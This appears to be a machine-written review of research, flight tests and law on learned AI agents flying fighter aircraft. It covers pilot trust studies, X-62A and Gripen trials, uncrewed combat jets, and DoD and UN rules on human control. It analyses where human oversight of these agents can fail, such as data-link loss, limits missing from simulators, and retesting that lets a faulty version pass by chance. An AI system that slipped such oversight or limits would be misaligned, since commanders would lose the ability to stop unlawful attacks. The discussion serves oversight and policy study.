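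Earlier laboratory research, mostly with students, had found that one faulty machine can reduce people's trust in a whole group of machines. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes an Air Force experiment that tested for this effect in 13 experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones. In four of the scenarios, one drone fell behind the formation and then corrected itself. According to Mator and Piper, who presented the design, pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before a controller told them about it. At the end of each scenario, the pilot picked one drone to attack a ground target.

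The pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly when another drone went wrong. Giving the drones different names and supposed abilities made no difference either. But the faulty drone raised their workload.

This suggests that experienced pilots can judge drones individually, but 13 people are too few to rule out a spoiling effect. A simple before-and-after comparison of 13 people would reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.85 standard deviations. Joseph Lyons, who led the study, warned against relying on a single small experiment. The error was also mild, since the drone only drifted out of formation and returned. Pilots might react very differently to a drone that attacks the wrong target.

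*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment on how people direct drones when the drones' information is sometimes wrong. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience used an F-16 simulator and a tablet to direct four drones against air defences. Each mission contained five radar signals, some from real targets and some from decoys. The system combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score, and the exercise's rules of engagement treated a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. The researchers made some of the scores misleading. Participants could check each drone's own data, and they learned soon after each decision whether it had been right.

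Participants' trust averaged 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.4 in those with mostly bad ones. They also followed recommendations less often when the recommendations were bad, as they should if their trust is calibrated. But they identified fewer signals correctly in the missions with mostly bad recommendations, so misleading information led to worse decisions even though a person made every decision to attack.

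Scielzo and Lin also report that first impressions lasted. Trust stayed low in a mission where the first three recommendations were wrong and the last two right, and stayed high in one where the first three were right and the last two wrong. But the high-trust mission had one more correct recommendation overall, so the difference in trust may not be due to order alone. The paper's printed schedule also contradicts its text about two of the four missions, although the trust scores fit the text.

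Feedback probably helped participants a lot, because they quickly found out whether a target had been real and could adjust their trust. In war, a pilot may never learn what a distant drone hit, and so could trust it too much or too little for much longer.

### From practice flights to war

Most of these experiments are very small. If nine pilots each faced one failure by an agent and all nine caught it, similar pilots could still miss as many as 28% of such failures, at 95% confidence. None of the studies described here reports how often supervising pilots caught an agent that was about to break a rule of engagement, which is the kind of failure that matters most in law.

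The Iowa research also relied heavily on test pilots, whose job is to find faults in aircraft. They may watch an agent more sceptically than squadron pilots would, or they may be more comfortable with experimental automation. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell which way this shifts the results. Participants in a trust experiment also know that researchers are studying how they watch the agent, so they probably watch it more carefully than they would after many uneventful missions.

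Mock combat removes the fear of being shot down, the pressure to save another crew, and the knowledge that a wrong decision will kill someone. In real combat, these could make pilots more cautious about an agent or more willing to hand control to it. A pilot inside an agent-controlled jet also has a strong personal reason to monitor it and feels its movements directly. Jbeily points out that drone wingmen may be dozens or even hundreds of miles away, where a pilot can follow them only on a display.

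Distance and speed also limit what a supervisor can prevent. In the Air Force experiment, pilots had 20 seconds to report a drone that had left its place. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers nearly 3 nautical miles in that time. A report within 20 seconds may be soon enough to correct a route, but not to stop a shot or a close pass. A pilot supervising several drones also has to notice which one needs attention. In an earlier experiment with civilian search-and-rescue drones, Beth Hartzler of the training company CAE found that people performed significantly worse as their workload rose.

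Researchers can study supervision directly by testing what pilots know, rather than relying on what they say about their trust. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness While Controlling*, gave a pilot more and more drones to control, asked where particular ones were, and timed how long the pilot's gaze took to respond. This delay matters for oversight because a pilot who takes several seconds to find a drone on the display will take at least that long to stop it.

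## Flight tests: agents flying real aircraft

Developers who put an agent into a real fighter have to deal with debris, overstressed wings and the person in the other aircraft, all of which a simulator can leave out. So far they have mostly done this by restricting the agent and keeping a pilot on board. The public record of these flights consists largely of briefings, press releases and short news reports, which describe the agents' manoeuvres more fully than the limits on the agents.

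### From the simulator to the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 whose flight controls can imitate those of other aircraft. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that DARPA, the US Air Force and Lockheed Martin began loading agents into it in 2022 and first flew them that December. The agents send commands to a separate part of the flight controls, in the same form they use for the simulated aircraft. Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A calls this a "sandbox for autonomy".

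The agents had taught themselves to dogfight in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed the Air Combat Evolution programme for DARPA, said they consistently beat human pilots there. But the simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane", so the team added structural limits before the live flights.

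A missing structural limit can inflate a win rate considerably. An aircraft in a level turn at speed $v$ that pulls $n$ times the force of gravity $g$ changes direction at the rate

$$\omega = \frac{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}{v}$$

At 400 knots, an aircraft pulling nine times the force of gravity turns at about 24 degrees per second. A simulated aircraft that could pull twelve would turn at about 33, reversing its direction in 5.5 seconds instead of 7.4. Twelve is an invented figure, since nobody has published how hard the simulated aircraft turned, and a real wing might not produce enough lift for it at that speed. But an agent that had learned to win with such turns would have to relearn some of its tactics once it could no longer make them, and its earlier wins would be poor evidence of how well the restricted version fights.

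The X-62A also had what TWZ calls "safety trips", limits written into the software. They define the conditions in which the agent may fly, help it avoid the ground and other aircraft, and block some uses of weapons. (TWZ writes that they prevent weapons use in "authorized" scenarios, presumably a slip for "unauthorized".) Col. James Valpiani, then commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, pointed to a similar system that pilots already use, the F-16's collision avoidance system, which takes control if the pilot is about to hit something and has saved a number of lives.

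The published accounts give no information on whether the agents trained with these limits or were subject to them only in the aircraft, or on how often the safety trips activated. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the good behaviour came from the agents themselves.

During the tests, the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, according to the 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base, and TWZ reports that the agents were reprogrammed nearly daily. Engineers could load a new agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, or sometimes after take-off. This makes development fast, but it also means the flights were not repeated trials of one agent, and the last version could have had a fault that none of the earlier ones had.

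### The dogfights of September 2023

In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team tested defensive set-ups first, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose engagements. This order makes sense for safety because the human pilot largely controls the distance between the aircraft while chasing the agent, but the agent takes over much of that control when it attacks. In a head-on pass, both sides have very little time to correct a mistake. Students at the Test Pilot School played a major part in designing the tests. Some engagements started with one aircraft at a disadvantage.

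The published figures for the head-on passes conflict. In the programme's video, the school's deputy commandant, Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, says that the aircraft "got as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the X-62A often came within 2,000 feet of its opponent while flying at Mach 2. At high altitude, Mach 2 is about 1,300 miles per hour, so two aircraft meeting head-on at that speed would close at about 2,600. Karlen's figure of 1,200 makes more sense as a closing speed, with each aircraft flying at about 600 miles per hour, below the speed of sound. The magazine may have mistaken the closing speed for the speed of one aircraft. Karlen also gives 2,000 feet as the closest approach, whereas the magazine suggests that the aircraft regularly came closer.

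Two aircraft 2,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour will collide in 1.1 seconds if neither turns. A safety pilot who noticed the danger only then would have almost no time to react, so safety in these passes must have depended largely on the careful build-up and the automatic limits.

Accounts differ on the number of flights too. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights began. TWZ counts 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, which might include some of the dogfights. Nobody has published how many engagements took place.

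Two pilots were aboard during the earlier flights and switched between agents to compare them. Hefron said they never had to take control away from the AI, and the 412th Test Wing reports the same of the safety pilots in the dogfights. These statements cover only interventions by the pilots, who might have had no reason to take over if an automatic limit had already stopped a dangerous manoeuvre.

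### No violations of the training rules

In the programme's video, a speaker whom TWZ could not identify says that "there were no violations of the training rules" in the test campaign, and describes those rules as codifying safety and ethical norms. According to the summary of the same video in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

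If the statement is accurate, these agents fought under a constraint that the AlphaDogfight agents never had. One of those rules bans front-quarter gun attacks within 9,000 feet. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour go from 9,000 feet apart to 2,000 in about four seconds. An agent that followed the rule could not have made a front-quarter gun attack in those four seconds, which rules out the tactic that won the 2020 contest. Heron Systems, the winner, had by then become part of Shield AI, one of the companies working on the X-62A. It is unknown what the X-62A's agents did instead of head-on gun attacks.

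The statement is weaker evidence about the 500-foot separation rule, because the closest approach Karlen mentions is four times the required distance. An agent that stays that far away complies with the rule, but the test shows little about how it would behave near the limit. The team may have set a wider margin for the tests, which would be sensible with a person in the other aircraft.

The claim also comes from the programme itself, which did not list the rules or describe how anyone checked them. The X-62A did fight, so its record cannot come from doing nothing, as some strike planners' records did, but the public cannot tell whether it fought cautiously.

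### Results that remain secret

Hefron declined to say who won, citing classification, and Breaking Defense reports that officials withheld the win/loss ratio for "national security" reasons. Valpiani said only that the agents "performed well in general". Hefron said that asking who won misses some of the nuance of the tests, which were meant to teach the programme how to fly such software safely. That is a fair description of the programme, but the withheld ratio would matter most for estimating how much the rules reduced the agents' performance.

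Even a public win rate would not be enough to compare agents with and without the rules, because the X-62A never flew without its limits and could not safely have done so. That comparison has to come from simulation. DARPA's team was well placed to make at least part of it, since it had agents from before and after it added structural limits, but no such result is public.

Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told TWZ that "we win 99.9% of engagements with our fighter jet AI pilot". He did not say who the opponents were, whether the engagements took place in simulation or which rules applied. If the opponents were weak or the agent did not have to follow training rules, an air force could infer little from the figure about an agent that does have to follow them.

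In another test, EpiSci, a contestant in the AlphaDogfight Trials and a partner in the X-62A work, restricted an agent to behaviour useful for training beginners. The agent's task was to help them learn, not to win. An agent that beat every beginner with surprising tactics would have failed at this task, because the Swedish pilots wanted predictability in basic training. Its developers could judge the restriction by whether students learned rather than by how many fights the agent gave up.

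### Flights from 2025 to December 2026

Since then, agents have flown more types of aircraft, and at longer ranges. The table lists the main tests and what is known about the agent, the people and the limits in each.

| Test | Was the agent learned? | What people did | Limits described in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripen E with Helsing's agent, May and June 2025 | Yes, by reinforcement learning | A pilot aboard could take over and received cues to fire simulated weapons | None |
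| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | Called "AI", method not stated | Not described | "User-established operational limits", tested in a parallel programme but not named |
| Converted F-16, announced July 2026 | Called an "AI agent", method not stated | A pilot aboard monitored it and could switch to human control | None |
| F-22 with an uncrewed YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Unclear | The F-22 pilot gave high-level directives | None |
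| Gripen E with Saab's own agents, announced November 2026 | Yes, in simulation | Not described | None |
| Uncrewed jets in formation, reported November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | None |

The X-62A intercepts tested the agents' ability to find another aircraft with a sensor, which the AlphaDogfight Trials had left out. In April 2026 the agents used live data from an infrared sensor in a pod under the X-62A to steer it towards a real target. The target was a T-38, a two-seat training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Infrared sensors find a target by its heat and measure its direction well, but its distance less reliably.

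D'Urso reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but does not give the number of failed attempts, so the agents could do the task repeatedly, but their success rate is unknown. Even if the agents made exactly 27 attempts and all succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. An intercept ends when the aircraft reaches its position. The Air Force did not describe the agents deciding whether the target was hostile, which the rules of engagement would require before a shot.

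A second programme in the same month is more relevant to pilots' rules. Kohler explains in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Test Pilot School tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within operational limits that the user sets. In the same programme, the school installed an agent from an outside supplier. This suggests why an air force would want limits outside the agent. If it uses software from several companies, it can set a minimum altitude once and apply it to all of them, without relying on each company's choice of reward. Kohler does not say which limits the school tested, how often an agent reached them or whether they ever failed.

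### Agents on standard F-16s

The X-62A is a unique aircraft with unusual safety features, so success on it does not guarantee that an agent can fly an ordinary fighter. DARPA's July 2026 flights on a standard F-16 addressed this. DARPA reports that the aircraft's conversion kit, developed under a programme called VENOM, connects an agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. According to TWZ, the Air Force began by converting six aircraft.

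The flights prepare for AI Reinforcements, a DARPA programme for combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. It will use the converted F-16s to test multiple agents in the air, and eventually to have human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft. Valpiani, who managed the programme until that month, said many hard questions remain about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in the confusion of modern warfare.

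The July announcement establishes that an agent flew a converted F-16 while a pilot watched, but it includes no results from combat manoeuvres and no list of limits. Aviation Week has since described mock dogfights within visual range as routine, which implies many more flights than the published accounts cover. But without counts of engagements, takeovers and automatic interventions, readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

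### Who decides to fire: the Gripen trials

In Sweden, an agent called Centaur flew a Gripen E fighter in three tests in May and June 2025. Helsing, which makes Centaur, says it trains the agent by reinforcement learning, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. The tests also checked how the agent performed when the mission changed or essential data were missing. Such conditions test reliability better than repeating a familiar scenario, but neither Helsing nor Saab has published a success rate.

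Saab (2025) announced that in these flights the Gripen gave control to Centaur, which manoeuvred by itself and "cued the pilot to fire". On this description, the pilot was on the loop for the flying but in the loop for the shot. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* gives the same account and notes that the weapons were simulated.

Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* instead reports that Centaur "issued fire commands" against another Gripen while a safety pilot stood ready to take over. Taken literally, this would mean the pilot was on the loop for the shot as well. Saab's own wording is the better evidence, and "fire commands" is probably a loose description of the cues. The difference had no consequences with simulated missiles, but in a real engagement it would determine whether a missile is fired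 when the pilot does nothing.

Reports also disagree about the first two flights. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) says these took place "via a simulator", while Saab counts all three as flights with the agent in a Gripen E. Both could be partly right if the first two flights took place in the air against simulated opponents. In the third, Centaur faced a real, crewed Gripen D, and sensor data tracked the target, according to Breaking Defense. Shephard writes that the pilot followed the agent's commands in this flight, but Saab's announcement describes a handover of control. After a handover, the pilot can no longer stop a bad command by refusing to carry it out, and has to notice it and take back the controls.

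In November 2026 Saab reported that it had flown its own AI agents on the Gripen E. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) says they were trained for a variety of air combat tasks. According to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, they gathered millions of simulated flight hours and learned by having their actions evaluated against set objectives. That sounds like reinforcement learning, although Saab refers only to "various AI techniques". The agent controlled the aircraft in scenarios beyond visual range. The account does not mention what the pilot did, whether the agent could cue or fire weapons, or what limits applied. It says Saab built in safety and control from the outset but does not explain how.

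Saab also says that real flights have "validated" its agents' ability to fight beyond visual range. The flights show that software trained in simulation can run on an operational fighter, which is not tested in many simulation studies. We cannot conclude more than that without the number of flights, the opponents' behaviour or the results.

### Aircraft with nobody aboard

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fight alongside crewed fighters. These jets have no safety pilot on board, so people have to act through a data link or set limits in advance.

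Crewed fighters first directed a stand-in for such aircraft, the MQ-20 Avenger drone. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 over Nevada, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In a later test, an F-22 pilot told an MQ-20 to manoeuvre, change its route, fly patrols and carry out simulated engagements, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

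The first such test with one of the new jets followed in October 2026. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, built by Anduril. The jet's software determined how to carry them out, including in simulated combat tasks. This fits the argument that people can direct slow decisions but not individual movements. How much control the pilot had depends on how specific the directives were, since "patrol this area" leaves far more to the software than "follow that aircraft and do not fire". The Air Force has not published the directives.

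Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that several uncrewed jets running Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation in November 2026 and carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. Formation flying is familiar doctrine, but developers can produce it with either a hand-written rule or a learned policy, so it does not show how the software works.

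Sources also differ on how autonomous these aircraft are. After Hivemind flew on the YFQ-44A in early 2026, Shield AI (2026) wrote that it had demonstrated "full mission autonomy". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* calls the testing "semi-autonomous". The two phrases may describe the same flights. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) says that the software completed every test point needed to show full integration, a result about engineering, not judgement in combat.

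Shield AI distinguishes mission autonomy, which makes the tactical decisions, from platform autonomy, which keeps the jet stable and airworthy. Structural limits and a minimum altitude fit well in the platform software, where they would apply no matter which company's agent makes the decisions. A rule about whom to shoot at cannot go there unless that software also has the target's identity. The mission software therefore has to enforce the rules of engagement, or a person has to release each weapon.

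The U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026), the caption to a photograph from July 2026, records that the YFQ-44A fired a real AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile. The Air Force had first flown the jet with inert missiles. In the caption, it calls the aircraft autonomous but does not say who gave the command to fire. The launch is evidence that the jet can carry and fire the weapon, but not that its software can choose a target.

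The US Navy has also flown uncrewed autonomous aircraft. NAVAIR (2026), its aviation command, described a mission in which a BQM-177A, normally a target drone, flew out of its remote operator's sight. NAVAIR and Shield AI had tested the basic flight controls and behaviours the previous August and plan further exercises.

### How many flight hours would be enough

Javorsek argued in his 2022 briefing that agents need many supervised flight hours before people can justifiably trust them. Simple statistics support him. If an agent flies $n$ independent hours without a failure, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about

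$$\frac{3}{n} \text{ per hour}$$

The same formula gives the 275 million miles he cited for self-driving cars. Driving that far without a death would show that the cars' death rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers.

If an air force accepted one serious accident per 50,000 fighter flight hours, an agent would need to fly 150,000 hours without one to show that it meets this standard. Six converted F-16s, each flying 250 hours a year with an agent in control, would take a century to do this. These figures are invented, but even if they were changed moderately, the flying would still take longer than a test programme lasts.

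More common problems are much easier to measure. Showing that pilots need to take over less than once in 100 hours requires 300 hours without a takeover, which the same six aircraft could fly in under three months. The early flights provide less evidence than this. If 21 flights of the X-62A passed without a takeover, and the flights are treated as independent trials of one agent, up to 13% of similar flights could still need one.

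Engineers constantly revise the agents, which makes the problem worse because hours flown by last month's version count only partly towards this month's. A limit outside the learned policy, such as an altitude limit, can stay in place while engineers replace the agents, so it accumulates flight hours with all of them. It would still need testing with each new agent, because one that dives more steeply might reach the limit in a condition that no earlier agent had produced.

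Some flight hours are also more informative than others. An hour of level flight between engagements reveals little about head-on passes, and 100 intercepts of a cooperative T-38 reveal little about an enemy who is trying to deceive the agent. Simulation can supply rare situations in large numbers, and Valpiani said that the X-62A's dogfights went ahead only after simulations showed that the agents were routinely safe. But simulation cannot reveal the simulator's own errors, as the missing structural limits show. Finding those requires supervised flights, and even a few can be valuable.

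The record of supervised flights is strongest for agents with set limits, in scenarios the testers prepared, with a pilot ready to take over. Several agents have flown real fighters under those conditions without a reported accident. Removing the pilot removes the protection against failures that nobody foresaw when writing the limits. Valpiani said in 2024 that there was no civil or military route to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems, because people cannot fully understand or verify them. The X-62A could still fly because it had a safety pilot.

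An operator on the ground or in another aircraft can replace that pilot only while the data link works. Shield AI advertises Hivemind for missions in which "the datalink goes dark", and Tseng describes aircraft that carry out a commander's intent without a remote pilot or communications. Nobody can correct the agent on such a mission, so any rule it must follow has to be enforced on board. No public flight test has measured how often a learned agent follows its rules under those conditions.

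## Law and policy: what human control is required

An uncrewed jet that loses its data link has to fight by the rules already on board. No treaty specifies what those rules must be for an autonomous weapon, or how much of an attack a person must decide. The texts on these questions range from binding law to proposals.

| Text | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack | Binding law | All states and their forces in armed conflict |
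| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) | Binding treaty law | States that have joined the Protocol, including Sweden but not the United States or Türkiye |
| Directive 3000.09 | Policy | The US Department of Defense |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | Recommendations | Nobody |
| The UN expert group's text of September 2026 | Agreed wording without legal force | Nobody |
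| The bans and limits that the Red Cross wants | Proposals | Nobody |

### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets out American policy on autonomous weapons. The version of 25 January 2023, which Sari (2026) still cites in a working paper on target selection, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes systems with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who supervises the system and can override it.

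A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and choose when to fire. The classification therefore depends on who selects the target, even if software releases the missile. Sari notes that the Directive defines an operator as a person, so software cannot select targets on the operator's behalf.

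The Directive requires weapons of both kinds to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not fix a level. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons and situations, and that judgement over the use of force does not require manual control. On this reading, a commander who decides where, when and against what to send an agent may have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody approves individual shots.

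Developers must show in realistic tests that the weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get input from the operator. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators and show them what the system is doing. Much of the published research on learned agents would not meet these requirements. The Brazilian behaviour-tree agent, for example, trained against opponents that did not adapt.

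Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins the second.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though not from the rest of the Directive:

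- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they select only equipment as targets
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, with the same restriction
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, but not the legal review that forms part of it. The Directive is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

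### How the Directive would classify a learned agent

| What the agent does | Probable category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvres only, while a person selects the target and fires | Semi-autonomous if the aircraft is armed, outside the Directive if it is not | No |
| Recommends a shot, which a person accepts or refuses | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Fires at a target that a person has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
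| Selects a target and fires | Autonomous, even if a pilot can override it | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

Mock dogfights with simulated weapons would normally fall in the first row. But an agent that only manoeuvres can still influence who gets shot, because turning towards one opponent and away from another determines which one the pilot can attack.

Saab says that the agent "cued the pilot to fire" in the 2025 Gripen flights. This matches the second row, although the Directive does not apply to Sweden. Even in this category, the pilot may judge poorly. In Scielzo and Lin's experiment, bad recommendations led people to make worse decisions.

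The last two rows can describe the same agent under different orders. If a pilot picks out four aircraft on the display and orders an attack, the pilot has selected the target group, but if the pilot orders the agent to clear an area of enemy fighters, the agent selects the targets. An agent that can do both has an autonomous mode, so it loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons even if pilots rarely use that mode. Designers who want to keep the exemption would need a hard limit that blocks the firing command until a person has designated the target.

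The exemptions for defence could cover an agent that only shoots down missiles aimed at its own aircraft, but probably not one that seeks out enemy aircraft to fight.

If communications fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The operator may therefore choose the target before the link is lost, but the agent may not choose another afterwards.

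### What the law of armed conflict requires in the air

According to *Autonomous Weapon* (Goussac, 2021), existing law limits autonomous weapons through rules on weapons and their use, duties to obtain legal reviews and advice, and the responsibility of states and individuals. The law places its obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The people who send an agent, rather than the agent itself, can therefore break the law of armed conflict.

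Three duties matter most for attacks:

- **Distinction** means attacking only military targets and never civilians.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm it will probably cause is excessive compared with the direct military advantage that the attacker expects.
- **Precautions** include doing everything feasible to check what a target is, and cancelling the attack if it turns out to be civilian.

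Enemy fighters are lawful targets in a war, but they are harder to identify beyond visual range, where an airliner and a bomber both appear as tracks on a sensor. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. A human in the loop therefore does not ensure distinction between civilian and military aircraft. Proportionality can matter when wreckage would fall on a town. Additional Protocol I also forbids attacks on anyone parachuting from an aircraft in distress, a rule that an agent does not learn from a reward for kills.

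Some of these duties are easier to build into an agent than others. A hard limit can stop it from firing outside a set area or after a set time, but a limit that depends on identifying the target is only as reliable as the sensors and software that identify it. Proportionality requires someone to weigh expected harm against military advantage, and both may change during the mission. None of the rewards described in the simulation studies includes this judgement.

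Accepted violation rates also have no direct counterpart in the law of armed conflict. A designer can allow close passes in 5% of practice fights, but a commander has no such allowance for attacking civilians. One mistaken attack does not by itself prove a breach of the law, however, if the attacker took all feasible precautions. An agent's measured error rate matters because it helps a commander judge beforehand whether using the agent would be lawful. The 500-foot separation rule is not part of this law, so breaking it is not in itself an offence, and an agent that always kept it could still unlawfully fire at an airliner.

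States disagree about whether these duties imply a separate duty of human control. At a 2025 session of the UN talks, the United States argued that the law itself does not require human control. The United Kingdom accepted this but replied that human control is essential for complying with the law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The expert group had similarly confirmed in 2023 that control is needed to uphold distinction, proportionality and precautions, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes. On the American view, an agent that complied reliably without supervision would be lawful, but the British reply implies that nobody could count on such compliance without some human control.

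### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. States carry out these reviews themselves, and the article does not prescribe a method, provide for outside inspection or require states to publish the results. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

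Lawyers reviewing a conventional missile can examine a design that stays largely the same for years, but a learned agent may change within a week. Engineers reprogrammed the X-62A's agents nearly every day, and Article 36 does not define how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. A full review of every version would halt development, but if lawyers reviewed only the first version, they could approve behaviour that the agent no longer has.

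Directive 3000.09 deals with part of this problem. After a change to the system, including one that results from machine learning, developers must test it again to confirm that its safety features still work. Repeated testing has a statistical weakness, though. Suppose that an air force accepts a 5% violation rate and passes any version that completes 59 trials without a violation, and suppose that every version in fact breaks the rule 6% of the time. Each has about a 2.6% chance of passing:

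$$0.94^{59} \approx 0.026 \qquad\qquad 1-(1-0.026)^{27} \approx 0.51$$

After 27 versions, about a month of daily changes, at least one is more likely than not to have passed by luck. Reviewers would therefore need the results for the failed versions as well as for the one they are about to approve. They would also need trials that the engineers had not used to tune the agent.

A workable approach would be to review the fixed parts of the system once and thoroughly. These might include the list of permitted targets, the block on the firing command and the limits on area and time. Engineers could then retrain the manoeuvring policy within those limits, subject to a standard set of tests. Changing the targets, the weapons, the expected surroundings or the limits themselves would require a new full review. This approach works only if the learned policy cannot get round the fixed parts, for instance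 by flying the aircraft into a position where the identification software is unreliable, so the tests would have to cover this specifically.

It is also unclear which parts of a network need review. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, observes that the expert group's new definition could cover sensors and data processors merely because they can contribute to an autonomous attack. Article 36 might then apply to equipment that is not itself a weapon. In air combat, one aircraft might detect a target, software on a second might choose it, and a third might fire. These roles could change in flight, so reviewers might not know beforehand which combination to assess.

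### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 states joined the consensus.

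Under paragraph 25 of the report, a system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if it combines weapons with technological components "operating together" and can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chair said the new wording has the same meaning, but according to EJIL:Talk!, this is doubtful because components can operate together without being designed as one system.

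Shortly before the adoption, the chair read out how the group understood the paragraph. According to the UN transcript, the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. An agent that could shoot down a crewed fighter would count, even if its orders allowed it to attack only drones. The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified, such as a particular formation. A system that chooses its own targets within a category falls under the description, but the chair's explanation implies that one restricted to a formation picked by people may not. This distinction is close to the American one between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

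The report also requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. It covers responsibility and accountability, and includes measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. The chair summarised the report for the conference's preparatory committee a week later, as recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

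Türkiye put a narrower interpretation on record before joining the consensus. In its view, the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. Türkiye also takes them to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission limits that a person has authorised beforehand. Self-protection could cover much of what an agent does in a dogfight, so an agent that fires at an aircraft attacking it might comply under this interpretation without anyone approving the shot.

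### What the Red Cross and the states want

In a 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC proposes a "two-tier" approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict all others. It wants new law because states interpret the existing law differently, according to its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) responds to the July draft and sets out what the organisation wanted from the expert group. The draft would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for tests in realistic and variable conditions, and for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. These requirements would be hard to meet for a neural network that engineers retrain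 often. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the draft's paragraph on human control, which included oversight by a "responsible chain of command".

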